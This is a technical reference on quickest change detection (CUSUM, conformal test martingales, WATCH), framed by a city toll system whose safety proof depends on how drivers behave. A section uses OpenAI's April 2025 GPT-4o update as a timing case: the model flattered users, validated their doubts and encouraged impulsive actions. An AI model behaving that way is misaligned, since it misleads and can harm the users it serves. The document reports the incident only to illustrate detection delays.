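For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the information rate is $I = \delta^2/2$. A shift of half a standard deviation gives $I = 0.125$, and with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ the bound gives

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{0.125} = \frac{6.9}{0.125} \approx 55 \text{ periods.}$$

This figure is a large-$\gamma$ approximation, and it is too high at $\gamma = 1{,}000$. Moustakides and colleagues computed the exact worst-case delay of CUSUM as 30.6 periods. The exact delay is shorter partly because the threshold is lower, 4.3 instead of 6.9, and partly because the resets discard unlucky observations just after the change.

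| Average run length $\gamma$ | $\ln\gamma / I$ | Exact CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| 10,000 | 73.7 | 48.6 |

The formula overstates the delay by 22 to 25 periods in every row, but it correctly predicts that making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 periods each time. A city can therefore make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay, but it can do very little about a low information rate.

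What these numbers mean in practice depends on how often the data arrive. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that a delay of 60 samples is two months with daily data and one second with 60 samples a second. For a half-standard-deviation shift and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ periods:

| Data | One false alarm every | Delay by the formula | Exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|
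| Daily | 2.7 years | 8 weeks | 1 month |
| Weekly | 19 years | just over 1 year | 7 months |
| Quarterly | 250 years | nearly 14 years | 7.6 years |

A quarterly detector doesn't need to limit false alarms to one in 250 years. But even if the city accepts one every 25 years ($\gamma = 100$), the exact delay is 14.4 quarters, or about three and a half years, plus any reporting lag.

The table compares shifts of half a standard deviation in whatever figure the city receives, so the change in behaviour that this represents depends on how often the figures arrive. If the noise is independent from day to day, averaging over a week shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, so a shift of half a daily standard deviation becomes a shift of 1.3 weekly standard deviations. In that case, infrequent data are much less of a handicap than the table suggests. But averaging doesn't reduce noise that lasts the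 whole quarter, such as the effect of a weak economy, and this kind of noise is common in social statistics.

Because $I$ depends on the square of the shift, halving the shift quadruples the delay in the formula. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation gives $I = 0.031$ and a delay of 221 periods. The exact delay increases by less than this at ordinary false-alarm rates, and the ratio approaches four only as false alarms become very rare. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$, reducing the shift from one standard deviation to a half roughly triples the exact delay, from 10.3 periods to 30.6. If the shift is halved again, the delay is about 83 periods according to an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which is described in Bourazas's university lecture *Statistical Process Control* (2026).

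### When the city does not know the distributions

CUSUM needs both $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a city is unlikely to know either. A verified social model makes $f_0$ harder to specify because it permits a range of behaviour. The city wants to know whether the response has fallen below 200, so any response of 200 or more counts as acceptable behaviour before the change.

Ram and Ramdas extended the lower bound to this case. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that count as no change and $Q$ is the new distribution, the information rate becomes the divergence from $Q$ to the nearest member of the set:

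$$I(Q;\mathcal{P}) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

In the toll example, a response of 180 is 40 cars below the old response of 220 but only 20 below the nearest permitted one. The relevant shift is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation, and the formula gives 221 days instead of 55. Detection takes longer because the city is looking for invalidation, not just any change. The city could keep the faster detector, which compares 180 with 220, but its false-alarm guarantee no longer holds if the response moves within the permitted range. If the response settles at 205, for example, the proof still holds, but Siegmund's approximation puts the average time to an alarm at about 150 days.

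Ram and Ramdas also built a detector that reaches their bound, in the limit of rare false alarms, for data confined to a known interval. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the data count as unchanged as long as their mean is at most $m$. In place of the likelihood ratio, the detector uses the factor

$$1 + \lambda\left(\frac{x}{m} - 1\right),$$

which averages at most 1 whenever the mean is within the limit. It combines many values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large the change will be. The user needs to know the limit but neither distribution, which suits a safety proof well. The observations still have to be independent.

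When only the later distribution is unknown, a designer can prepare for the permitted change that is hardest to detect. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) study an observer who can run only one of several experiments at a time. They show that a detector designed for the least favourable distributions, meaning those hardest to detect, minimises the worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. In the toll example, a city that wants to detect any response of 180 or less would design for 180. If the response then falls to 100, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 7 to 8 days, compared with 5 or 6 for a detector designed for 100. The loss is small, and the city can calculate it in advance.

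The other approach is to estimate the new distribution from recent data and put the estimate into CUSUM. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that if the estimate uses a long stretch of data, observations from before the change bias it, while a short stretch makes it noisy.

Detection also requires learning the distribution before the change. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) covers data in which each observation depends on recent ones, and uses an empirical estimate in place of the unknown earlier distribution. Such an estimate needs a period in which nothing changes. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives a period long enough for its guarantees to hold. For a half-standard-deviation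 shift, a horizon of 10,000 days and a 5% chance of any false alarm, its formula gives about 4,500 days, or 12 years. The constants in such proofs are conservative, and a shorter period would often be enough in practice. But even one year without change would be hard to get with a new toll system, since drivers probably adapt most in the first months, when the city would be collecting its baseline.

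For such cases, Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixed the detection delay for one particular change and minimised the frequency of false alarms, reversing the usual approach of fixing the false-alarm rate and minimising the delay. Mei's approach seems more natural for a safety system, where the acceptable delay depends on how quickly harm builds up.

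### Dependent observations

Traffic on one day resembles traffic on the day before, because bad weather and school holidays last for more than a day. A detector designed for independent data treats a run of similar days as accumulating evidence of a change. Bourazas describes a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200. If each observation carries over half of the previous day's deviation from the mean, the true average run length is 38, so false alarms are more frequent. If the carry-over is negative, it rises to 743, and the detector is slower to detect real changes.

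The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to normal data and apply CUSUM to its prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This corrects the false-alarm rate, but a lasting shift in the mean is still harder to detect than it would be in independent data. With a carry-over of one half, each observation provides only a third as much information about the shift, so the formula's detection time rises from 55 days to 166. The time-series model can itself fail if drivers' habits change.

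*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of Lai's work, describes how he extended the theory to observations that depend on each other and do not share one distribution. The main requirement is that the average evidence per observation converges to a constant, which then replaces $I$. However, CUSUM is no longer guaranteed to be exactly optimal at every $\gamma$.

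### Changes that do not last and systems that have an end date

The bound also assumes that behaviour switches abruptly from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and stays there. If drivers change gradually, the early evidence is weaker than $I$ per day, so detection takes longer. If the change is brief, the data may return to normal before the total reaches the threshold. For example, a two-week rail strike could fill the bridge with commuters who have to drive whatever the toll, and a detector with an average delay of a month would probably miss the change.

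Setting an average run length doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over a long deployment. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, the chance of at least one in the first year is roughly 30%. Huang and Veeravalli point out that with a constant threshold this chance approaches certainty as the horizon grows. They instead use a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the system runs. Their guaranteed detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and they prove that no detector can avoid growth of that order.

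This gives some support to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to deploy a verified system for a limited period. If the approval lasts one year, the city doesn't need a rising threshold. It can keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% by setting $\gamma$ to about 7,300 days, and the exact delay in detecting a half-standard-deviation shift rises only from 31 days to about 46.

Average delay may also be the wrong target when an alarm is useless after a deadline. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) scores a detector by its chance of raising the alarm within a fixed window after a change begins, taking the worst case over when the changes occur and keeping the usual limit on the average run length. If the city had two weeks to act once drivers' response fell to 180, it would need to know the chance of an alarm within 14 days. It could not work that out from an average delay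 of 31 days, since some alarms come much sooner than the average and others much later.

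## How much harm is done before the alarm

A month's delay in detecting a change may be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. To judge a delay, the city has to estimate how much harm builds up from when drivers change their behaviour until the system stops acting on the outdated model.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose each dollar of toll has been keeping away 200 cars an hour, the lowest response the proof allows, and one day the figure falls to 160. Even at the maximum toll, 4,040 cars an hour now arrive at a bridge that carries 4,000, so a long queue no longer shrinks, and on some mornings it blocks the junction that ambulances use. The harm rate, $h$, is the average time the queue blocks the junction, say 20 minutes a day.

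The harm continues through three stages:

- **Reporting lag, $L$.** The toll operator takes three days to match number plates with exemptions before it can release a day's figures. The figures still arrive daily, so the lag counts only once, however many days of data the detector needs.
- **Detection.** CUSUM takes about $\ln\gamma / I$ days to raise the alarm. For a fall of 40 cars, or half a standard deviation, and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ days, that is 55 days.
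- **Response, $R$.** Engineers check the alarm, officials approve the switch to the fallback, and the fallback clears the queue. Say that this takes four days.

Multiplying the total delay by the harm rate gives

$$\text{harm} \approx h \times \left(L + \frac{\ln\gamma}{I} + R\right).$$

This formula is this reference's own approximation, not a published result. In the example, it gives 20 minutes a day for 62 days, or about 21 hours of blocked junction. The exact worst-case delay of CUSUM is 31 days instead of 55, which reduces the total to about 13 hours, so the formula is best used for a first estimate. It also assumes that harm starts on the day of the change, continues at a steady rate and ends when the fallback takes over.

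Manufacturers have made similar calculations for decades. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a cost model that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. The model multiplies the hourly cost of faulty production by the time it takes to obtain a result, detect the fault, find its cause and remove it. The time spent finding and removing the cause counts only if production continues during it. Likewise, if toll officials switch to the fallback as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, $R$ shrinks to little more than the time needed to clear the queue. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes the Lorenzen-Vance formula for detectors that carry evidence forward from earlier samples, as CUSUM does, so the precedent supports the general approach more than any exact figure.

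### Setting a harm budget

The toll proof promises that the queue will never exceed 500 cars. If drivers' response falls straight to 160, no monitor can keep that promise, because the harm begins before the evidence does. The city can instead set a limit $H$ on the total harm it will accept from one invalidation. The largest harm rate that fits this budget is

$$h_{\max} \approx \frac{H}{L + \ln\gamma / I + R}.$$

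With a budget of five hours and a total delay of 62 days, the queue may block the junction for just under 5 minutes a day. The blockage in the example is four times this limit. The city could reduce $h$ without improving detection, for instance by posting a police officer to keep the junction clear.

Alternatively, the city can work out how good its detector has to be. A five-hour budget lasts 15 days at 20 minutes a day. The reporting lag and the response take 7 of those days, which leaves 8 for detection, so $I$ must be at least 0.86. Only a shift of at least 1.3 standard deviations provides that much evidence. A two-hour budget would run out after 6 days, so even a perfect detector would be too late.

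The harm rate also affects how many false alarms are worth accepting. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) studies an observer who keeps updating the probability that a change has happened. When delay costs more, the best policy is to raise the alarm at a lower probability, which makes alarms earlier but more often false. The harm formula leads to a similar rule. If a false alarm costs $c$ and drivers leave the assumed range once every $M$ days on average, the daily cost that depends on $\gamma$ is roughly

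$$\frac{c}{\gamma} + \frac{h \ln\gamma}{I M},$$

which is smallest at $\gamma = cIM/h$. If a false alarm is as bad as two hours of blocked junction and $M$ is 2,000 days, the best $\gamma$ is 1,500 days. Doubling the harm rate halves it. The weak point is $M$, which a city with a new toll system can only guess.

### Which changes do the most harm

A larger change does harm faster, but the detector also finds it sooner. Suppose that at the maximum toll, every car an hour beyond the bridge's capacity adds half a minute a day of blocked junction. With the same lag, response time and false alarm rate as before, the formula gives:

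| New response (cars per dollar) | Blocked minutes a day | Days to detect | Blocked hours during detection | Blocked hours during lag and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 20 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| 130 | 110 | 18 | 33 | 13 |
| 100 | 200 | 9 | 29 | 23 |
| 50 | 350 | 4 | 23 | 41 |

The harm during detection is greatest for a moderate change, because a small change does little damage each day and a large one produces enough evidence for the detector to find it within days. But the harm during the lag and the response keeps growing with the size of the change. If drivers almost entirely stop responding to the toll, getting the figures sooner and deciding faster will help more than a better detector.

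### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how the parts of the delay can look in practice. The case is useful here only for its timing, because OpenAI had no verified social model of its users and the change was in the AI model, not in how people behaved.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of an update that made its model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

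| Date | Event | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update | Exposure begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | Detection |
| By Sunday 27 April | Two days of monitoring have made the problem clear | Detection |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm | Response |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours | Response |

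OpenAI took about three days from the first exposure to recognise the problem, and up to two more to remove the update. Changing the instructions on Sunday night reduced the harm rate while the update was being removed. $R$ would have been much longer if OpenAI had not had an earlier version ready to restore.

OpenAI had missed the problem before the release. Its offline tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In the formula, $I$ was close to zero for the measures OpenAI relied on. People often like flattery, so a larger trial of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

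In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, but if flattery gradually makes someone dependent on the model's approval, the evidence may take months to appear, and that longer delay is the reporting lag that matters.

### What scale does

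According to the same statement, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A system with that many users can do a lot of harm in a day, though it also produces much data.

Suppose that the toll system runs in $n$ identical cities and that drivers in all of them change on the same day, perhaps because a navigation app has started to advise them differently. The harm rate is $n$ times that of one city. If the random variation in each city is independent of the others, the evidence from the cities adds up as well. Halme and Koivunen write the joint probability of independent data streams as a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the information rate is also $n$ times as high. Writing $h_1$ and $I_1$ for the rates in one city, the formula becomes

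$$n h_1\left(L + \frac{\ln\gamma}{n I_1} + R\right) = \frac{h_1 \ln\gamma}{I_1} + n h_1 (L + R).$$

The number of cities, $n$, cancels out of the detection term. Ten cities suffer ten times as much harm a day as one, but the detector needs only a tenth as many days. The lag and the response take as long as before, so the harm done during them grows in proportion to $n$.

That result assumes that the designers know what the change will look like in each city. If it could have a different size in each of $K$ cities, the detector has to estimate all $K$ sizes while it watches. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for this case in which $\ln\gamma$ is replaced by roughly

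$$\ln\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\ln\ln\gamma,$$

apart from a constant that the theory does not specify. For ten cities and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the extra term is 9.7, which is more than $\ln\gamma$ itself. The detection time rises from 5.5 days to about 13, and much of the benefit of pooling the data disappears.

### Why correlated behaviour limits the gain

Driver behavior is correlated across cities because the same storms, school holidays and fuel prices affect many drivers at once. A shared toll system can add to this correlation, since a quirk in its software changes the tolls in every city on the same day.

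If each city's daily estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two cities have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

The $n$ cities therefore provide only as much information about a shared shift as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this effective sample approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.2, any number of cities is worth less than five independent ones. The same limit applies to individual people: if the correlation between drivers is only 0.01, 30,000 of them reveal no more about a shared shift than 100 independent drivers would.

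The table compares the two cases when the response falls from 200 to 160 in every city. All figures are total hours of blocked junctions across the cities.

| Cities | During lag and response | During detection, independent cities | During detection, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 | 52 |
| 50 | 117 | 18 | 199 |

When cities are correlated, detection always takes at least 11 days, so the harm done before detection eventually grows in proportion to the number of cities. In a very large system, the extra data doesn't speed up detection enough to offset the larger number of people affected.

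The limit applies when everyone shifts together. If drivers change in only half of the cities, and the designers know which half, the detector can measure the effect of the weather and holidays in the other half and subtract it. Halme and Koivunen note that a standard transformation can often make correlated normal data independent if the analyst knows the correlations from before the change. But the transformation cannot separate a shared shift from shared noise, because both move every city in the same direction.

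### When harm compounds

So far we have assumed a constant harm rate. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) point out in *Change-Point Detection for Lévy Processes* that this suits manufacturing, where the cost of discarded items rises steadily. It suits social systems less well. If drivers learn to register their cars as exempt and tell their colleagues, the number of exempt cars may grow by 5% a day, and the time the junction is blocked may grow with it. Halme and Koivunen mention that the effects of delay may also multiply in healthcare and power grid cascades.

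Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, worked out the theory for harm of this kind. His penalty for an alarm at time $T$ after a change at $\tau$ is

$$\frac{\beta^{(T-\tau+1)^+} - 1}{\beta - 1}.$$

For a delay of $d$ days, this equals $1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{d-1}$, the total harm when each day is $\beta$ times as bad as the day before. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $d$, the ordinary delay. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) shows the same limit for a continuous-time version of the problem.

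A rough rule follows from the delay formula. If harm grows at rate $g$ a day, so that $\beta = e^g$, then over a delay of $\ln\gamma / I$ days the harm rate grows by a factor of

$$e^{\,g \ln\gamma / I} = \gamma^{\,g/I}.$$

With $g = 0.05$, $I = 0.125$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the factor is $1{,}000^{0.4}$, or about 16. The 7 days of lag and response raise it to about 22. Making false alarms ten times rarer still adds 18 days to the delay, but the harm rate now grows 2.5-fold over those days.

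The rule uses a single typical delay, but real delays vary, and this variation raises the average harm when harm compounds. Suppose the delay is either 10 or 52 days with equal probability, so the average is 31 days. At 5% a day, harm grows 1.6-fold in the short case and 13-fold in the long one. The average growth is 7.6-fold, compared with 4.7-fold for a delay of exactly 31 days, because the long delay adds far more harm than the short one avoids.

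For CUSUM itself, a continuous-time approximation puts the average growth in harm at 12 to 13 times when $\gamma = 1{,}000$. This is below the rule's 16 only because the rule overstates the typical delay at this false alarm rate. As the limit on false alarms becomes stricter, the average rises above the rule's figure. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the chance that CUSUM has still not raised the alarm shrinks by about 6% a day after the change, slightly faster than the harm grows. At a $\gamma$ of about 5,000, it shrinks by only 5% a day, which matches the growth in harm, and the average has no finite value. For normally distributed data, this can happen whenever $g$ exceeds a quarter of $I$. Real harm would eventually level off, since a city has a limited number of cars, but the average would depend almost entirely on the rare cases in which the alarm came very late.

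This is why Poor found that ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with the best detector for compounding harm. The best detector turns out to be a small modification of it:

$$W_n = \max\{0,\ W_{n-1}\} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)} + \ln\beta.$$

The only important difference is the constant $\ln\beta$, which the detector adds every day. In the toll example, ordinary CUSUM treats a daily estimate as evidence of a change if it is below 180, halfway between the old response and the new one. Adding 0.05 a day raises that cutoff to 188. The modified detector needs a higher threshold to keep $\gamma$ at 1,000, and its average delay is about 33 days instead of 31. But very long delays are rarer, and by the same continuous-time approximation, harm grows about 8-fold on average instead of 12-fold or more.

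If $g$ is greater than $I$, the constant exceeds the average daily evidence that nothing has changed, so the total rises even while drivers behave as the proof assumes. The detector then works partly as a timer, stopping the system at fairly regular intervals regardless of the data, much like the limited deployment periods that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

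## Testing whether a model still fits without assuming how it will fail

The delays calculated so far assume that the city can describe the change it is looking for, such as a fall in drivers' response from 220 cars per dollar to 180. But drivers may change in a way that nobody described beforehand. Some machine learning methods need no description of the change, or even of normal behaviour. They compare each new prediction error with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the new errors no longer resemble the earlier ones.

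### Conformal p-values

Suppose the city's software forecasts the number of cars each morning. On nine earlier mornings, the actual number differed from the forecast by −60, −35, −20, −10, 5, 15, 30, 45 and 70 cars an hour. This morning it is 50 above the forecast. Only one of the earlier errors is larger, so the new error ranks second of ten. The conformal p-value turns this rank into a number between 0 and 1:

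$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : v_i > v_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i : v_i = v_n\}}{n}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the error on day $i$, the count includes the new day, and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With $u_n = 0.5$, the p-value is $(1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15$. A small p-value means unusually many cars came.

The calculation assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the same errors were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from a single fixed distribution are exchangeable. If the errors are exchangeable, this morning's error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent. This holds for any distribution of errors, however poor the forecasts. But ranks don't reflect how large an error is, so an error of 71 cars and an error of 700 would both rank first.

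### Betting against exchangeability

One p-value of 0.15 is weak evidence. To combine the evidence from many days, we can imagine a bettor who starts with 1 dollar and repeatedly bets that the next p-value will be small. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If the errors are exchangeable, both results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. P-values of 0.15, 0.30, 0.70, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10 would turn the dollar into 1.50, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53 and finally 3.80 dollars.

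The bettor's wealth $S_n$ is a test martingale. Any other bet would also work if its multiplier averages 1 over p-values between 0 and 1 and the bettor chooses it before seeing the next p-value. The bettor may use past p-values but not the raw data, because under exchangeability a martingale defined on the full data almost surely stays at its starting value and so could not accumulate evidence (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

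A bettor who grows rich in a fair game has been very lucky, or the game was not fair. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often luck can be the reason:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \leq \frac{1}{c}.$$

Suppose the bettor stops playing after reaching 100 dollars. Average wealth in a fair game cannot rise above the initial 1 dollar. If the chance of reaching 100 dollars were more than 1%, those cases alone would push the average above 1 dollar. So if the model still fits, an alarm set at 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, even if the city checks the wealth every day for decades.

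An average run length offers much less protection, because a detector set that way will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee: one limits the probability of a false alarm, and the other limits how often false alarms occur. Ville's cap makes the detector slower the longer it runs, even though it seems the obvious choice if every alarm would shut down the toll system.

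### Lost wealth and how restarting helps

While nothing changes, the bettor usually loses money. One win and one loss multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so after 100 days without a change a typical bettor has less than a millionth of a dollar. The average stays at 1 dollar only because a few extremely lucky bettors have fortunes. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) simulated a more cautious strategy over a million observations without a change, and the median bettor ended with $10^{-1720}$ of the starting wealth.

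The losses delay the alarm. Suppose drivers change so that 80% of p-values now fall below 0.5. Wealth then grows by about 20% a day. A bettor who still has the original dollar reaches 100 dollars in about 25 days. After 100 quiet days, reaching 100 dollars takes about another 102 days, and after a quiet year it takes about another ten months.

The remedy is to let a new bettor join with a fresh dollar every day. The Shiryaev-Roberts version raises the alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches $c$, and the CUSUM version when the richest of them has $c$:

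$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \geq c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \geq c.$$

With $c = 1{,}000$, the bettor who joined on the day of the change sets off the alarm in about 37 days, however long the quiet period lasted. The false-alarm guarantee is now an average run length of at least $c$. If the errors are exchangeable, the bettors' combined wealth rises by 1 dollar a day on average, because one new dollar comes in each day and the bets are fair, so it takes at least $c$ days on average to reach $c$ dollars. CUSUM takes at least as long, because the richest bettor never has more than the combined total.

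Volkhonskiy and colleagues had already reset the bettor's wealth in this way and acknowledged that this gave up the original theoretical guarantee. When they simulated a shift in the mean of normal data, their method's average delay in detecting it was not much longer than that of the best detectors, which are given the distributions before and after the shift.

### Deciding when to retrain

Conformal test martingales date from 2003, and Vovk and colleagues (2021) proposed using them to decide when to retrain a deployed model. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the test data to red wines. Within 1,599 red wines, the bettors' wealth reached about $10^{70}$.

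The delay before the alarm depended heavily on which measure of error the bettors bet on. For a neural network, the median delay was 55 wines with the signed error, which distinguishes forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, and 88 with the absolute error. For another model, switching to the absolute error raised the delay from 156 wines to 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs no alarm sounded. A city whose proof fails only when too many cars arrive should therefore use the signed error. Vovk and colleagues also found that the alarm tended to come soonest for the models whose accuracy suffered most.

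In some runs the wealth eventually stopped growing because the red wines had become part of the record and no longer looked unusual. Drivers' new habits could come to look normal in the same way, so if the bettors don't reach the threshold early enough, they may never reach it.

The paper proposes two schedules for retraining. Both split the training data into three parts, run a martingale for each part, and wait until two of the three agree. The variable schedule retrains when the Shiryaev-Roberts total reaches the model's intended lifespan. For a lifespan of a million observations, the average time to a false alarm in simulations was 1.1 million, but the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 million. The fixed schedule, which suits operators who need to plan ahead, sets a CUSUM threshold by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm within the lifespan is at most 3%.

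### WATCH

An ordinary conformal test raises the alarm after any lasting change in the errors, including a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises the alarm only for changes it cannot adapt to. In the toll system, the inputs might be the toll, the hour and the weather, and the outcome is the number of cars.

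WATCH gives each earlier error a weight $w_i$ instead of counting them all equally:

$$p_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_n\} + u_n \mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_n\}\big], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Each earlier day's weight is proportional to how much more common its inputs are now than before. Suppose half of the earlier days were wet, but 80% of days are wet this winter. Wet days are now 1.6 times as common as before and dry days 0.4 times as common, so an earlier wet day counts four times as much as an earlier dry one. If two of ten earlier errors were larger than today's and both occurred on wet days, the p-value rises from about 0.2 to about 0.32, making today's error less surprising because errors that large are normal on wet days.

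WATCH runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When its wealth passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and uses it to estimate the weights. The main martingale bets on the weighted p-values of the prediction errors. If only the main martingale detects a change, WATCH concludes that outcomes now respond differently to inputs. If both detect a change, it concludes that the inputs have shifted too far for the weights to correct. This second diagnosis can be wrong when inputs and responses change together, as they might if drivers adapted to a new pattern of tolls.

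Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three data sets of numerical records (medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials) and on images that they blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted. In one test, the mix of patients in the medical data shifted towards younger and better educated people, whose spending was easier to predict. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals and raised none. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale.

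To create harmful changes, they artificially altered the outcomes. They then compared WATCH with methods by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, which track how often the truth falls outside the model's prediction intervals. The table gives the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% cap on any false alarm | Interval tracking, 1% cap | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Interval tracking, average run length 20,000 |
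|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times as fast under the 1% cap. When both methods only had to meet an average run length, its advantage was much smaller, and it had none on the bicycle data. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. The change also came only 100 observations after deployment, before the bettors had lost much wealth.

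Adapting to new inputs can be a mistake when monitoring a safety proof. In the earlier example of shoppers and commuters, the proof failed only because the mix of drivers changed. If the forecasting software has data on each driver's type, WATCH may treat the new mix as a mild shift in inputs and adapt to it without raising an alarm, even though the proof has failed. Without that data, the same event looks like a change in how drivers respond, and WATCH should raise an alarm.

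The first four versions of the paper also wrongly stated that the weighted p-values were independent for any data distribution as long as the weights were correct. Prinster and colleagues found the error while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. They give a counterexample with three yes-or-no observations, in which the third depends on the order of the first two. A bettor can expect a profit of 8.3% on the third p-value even though the weights are correct, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The corrected theorem allows each observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order.

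The experiments meet this condition because their observations are independent, but the toll system does not because it sets each toll according to the latest queue. In the version the researchers ran, WATCH also compares every new error with the same fixed set of old ones once it starts adapting, which can make the p-values depend on each other. The guarantee then holds strictly only if the old set is large enough to represent the true distribution exactly, or if WATCH draws a new set each time.

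### When outcomes are missing or late

A prediction error can be calculated only once the outcome is known. The toll system counts cars within minutes, but it takes three days to learn which of them had a valid exemption. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no outcomes from deployment. A second model estimates the size of the first model's error from the inputs alone. The method uses old cases with known outcomes to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones. In deployment, it tracks the share of cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen. The second model's estimates can be quite inaccurate, as long as they rank most cases correctly.

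The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the share of cases that the second model wrongly flags does not grow after deployment. This condition held only about half the time in the paper's experiments, although when it failed, the share often grew by less than one percentage point. Across artificial shifts in four data sets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

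Amoukou and colleagues also tested their method on US census data, making this one of the few tests to use real social change rather than simulated change. They trained models on 2014 data from one state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. Only 2% of the alarms were false, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

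This method cannot detect a change in how people respond to the same conditions, which is the change that matters for a verified social model. If drivers respond less to the same toll at the same hour in the same weather, the inputs are unchanged, so the estimated errors stay the same and the method raises no alarm.

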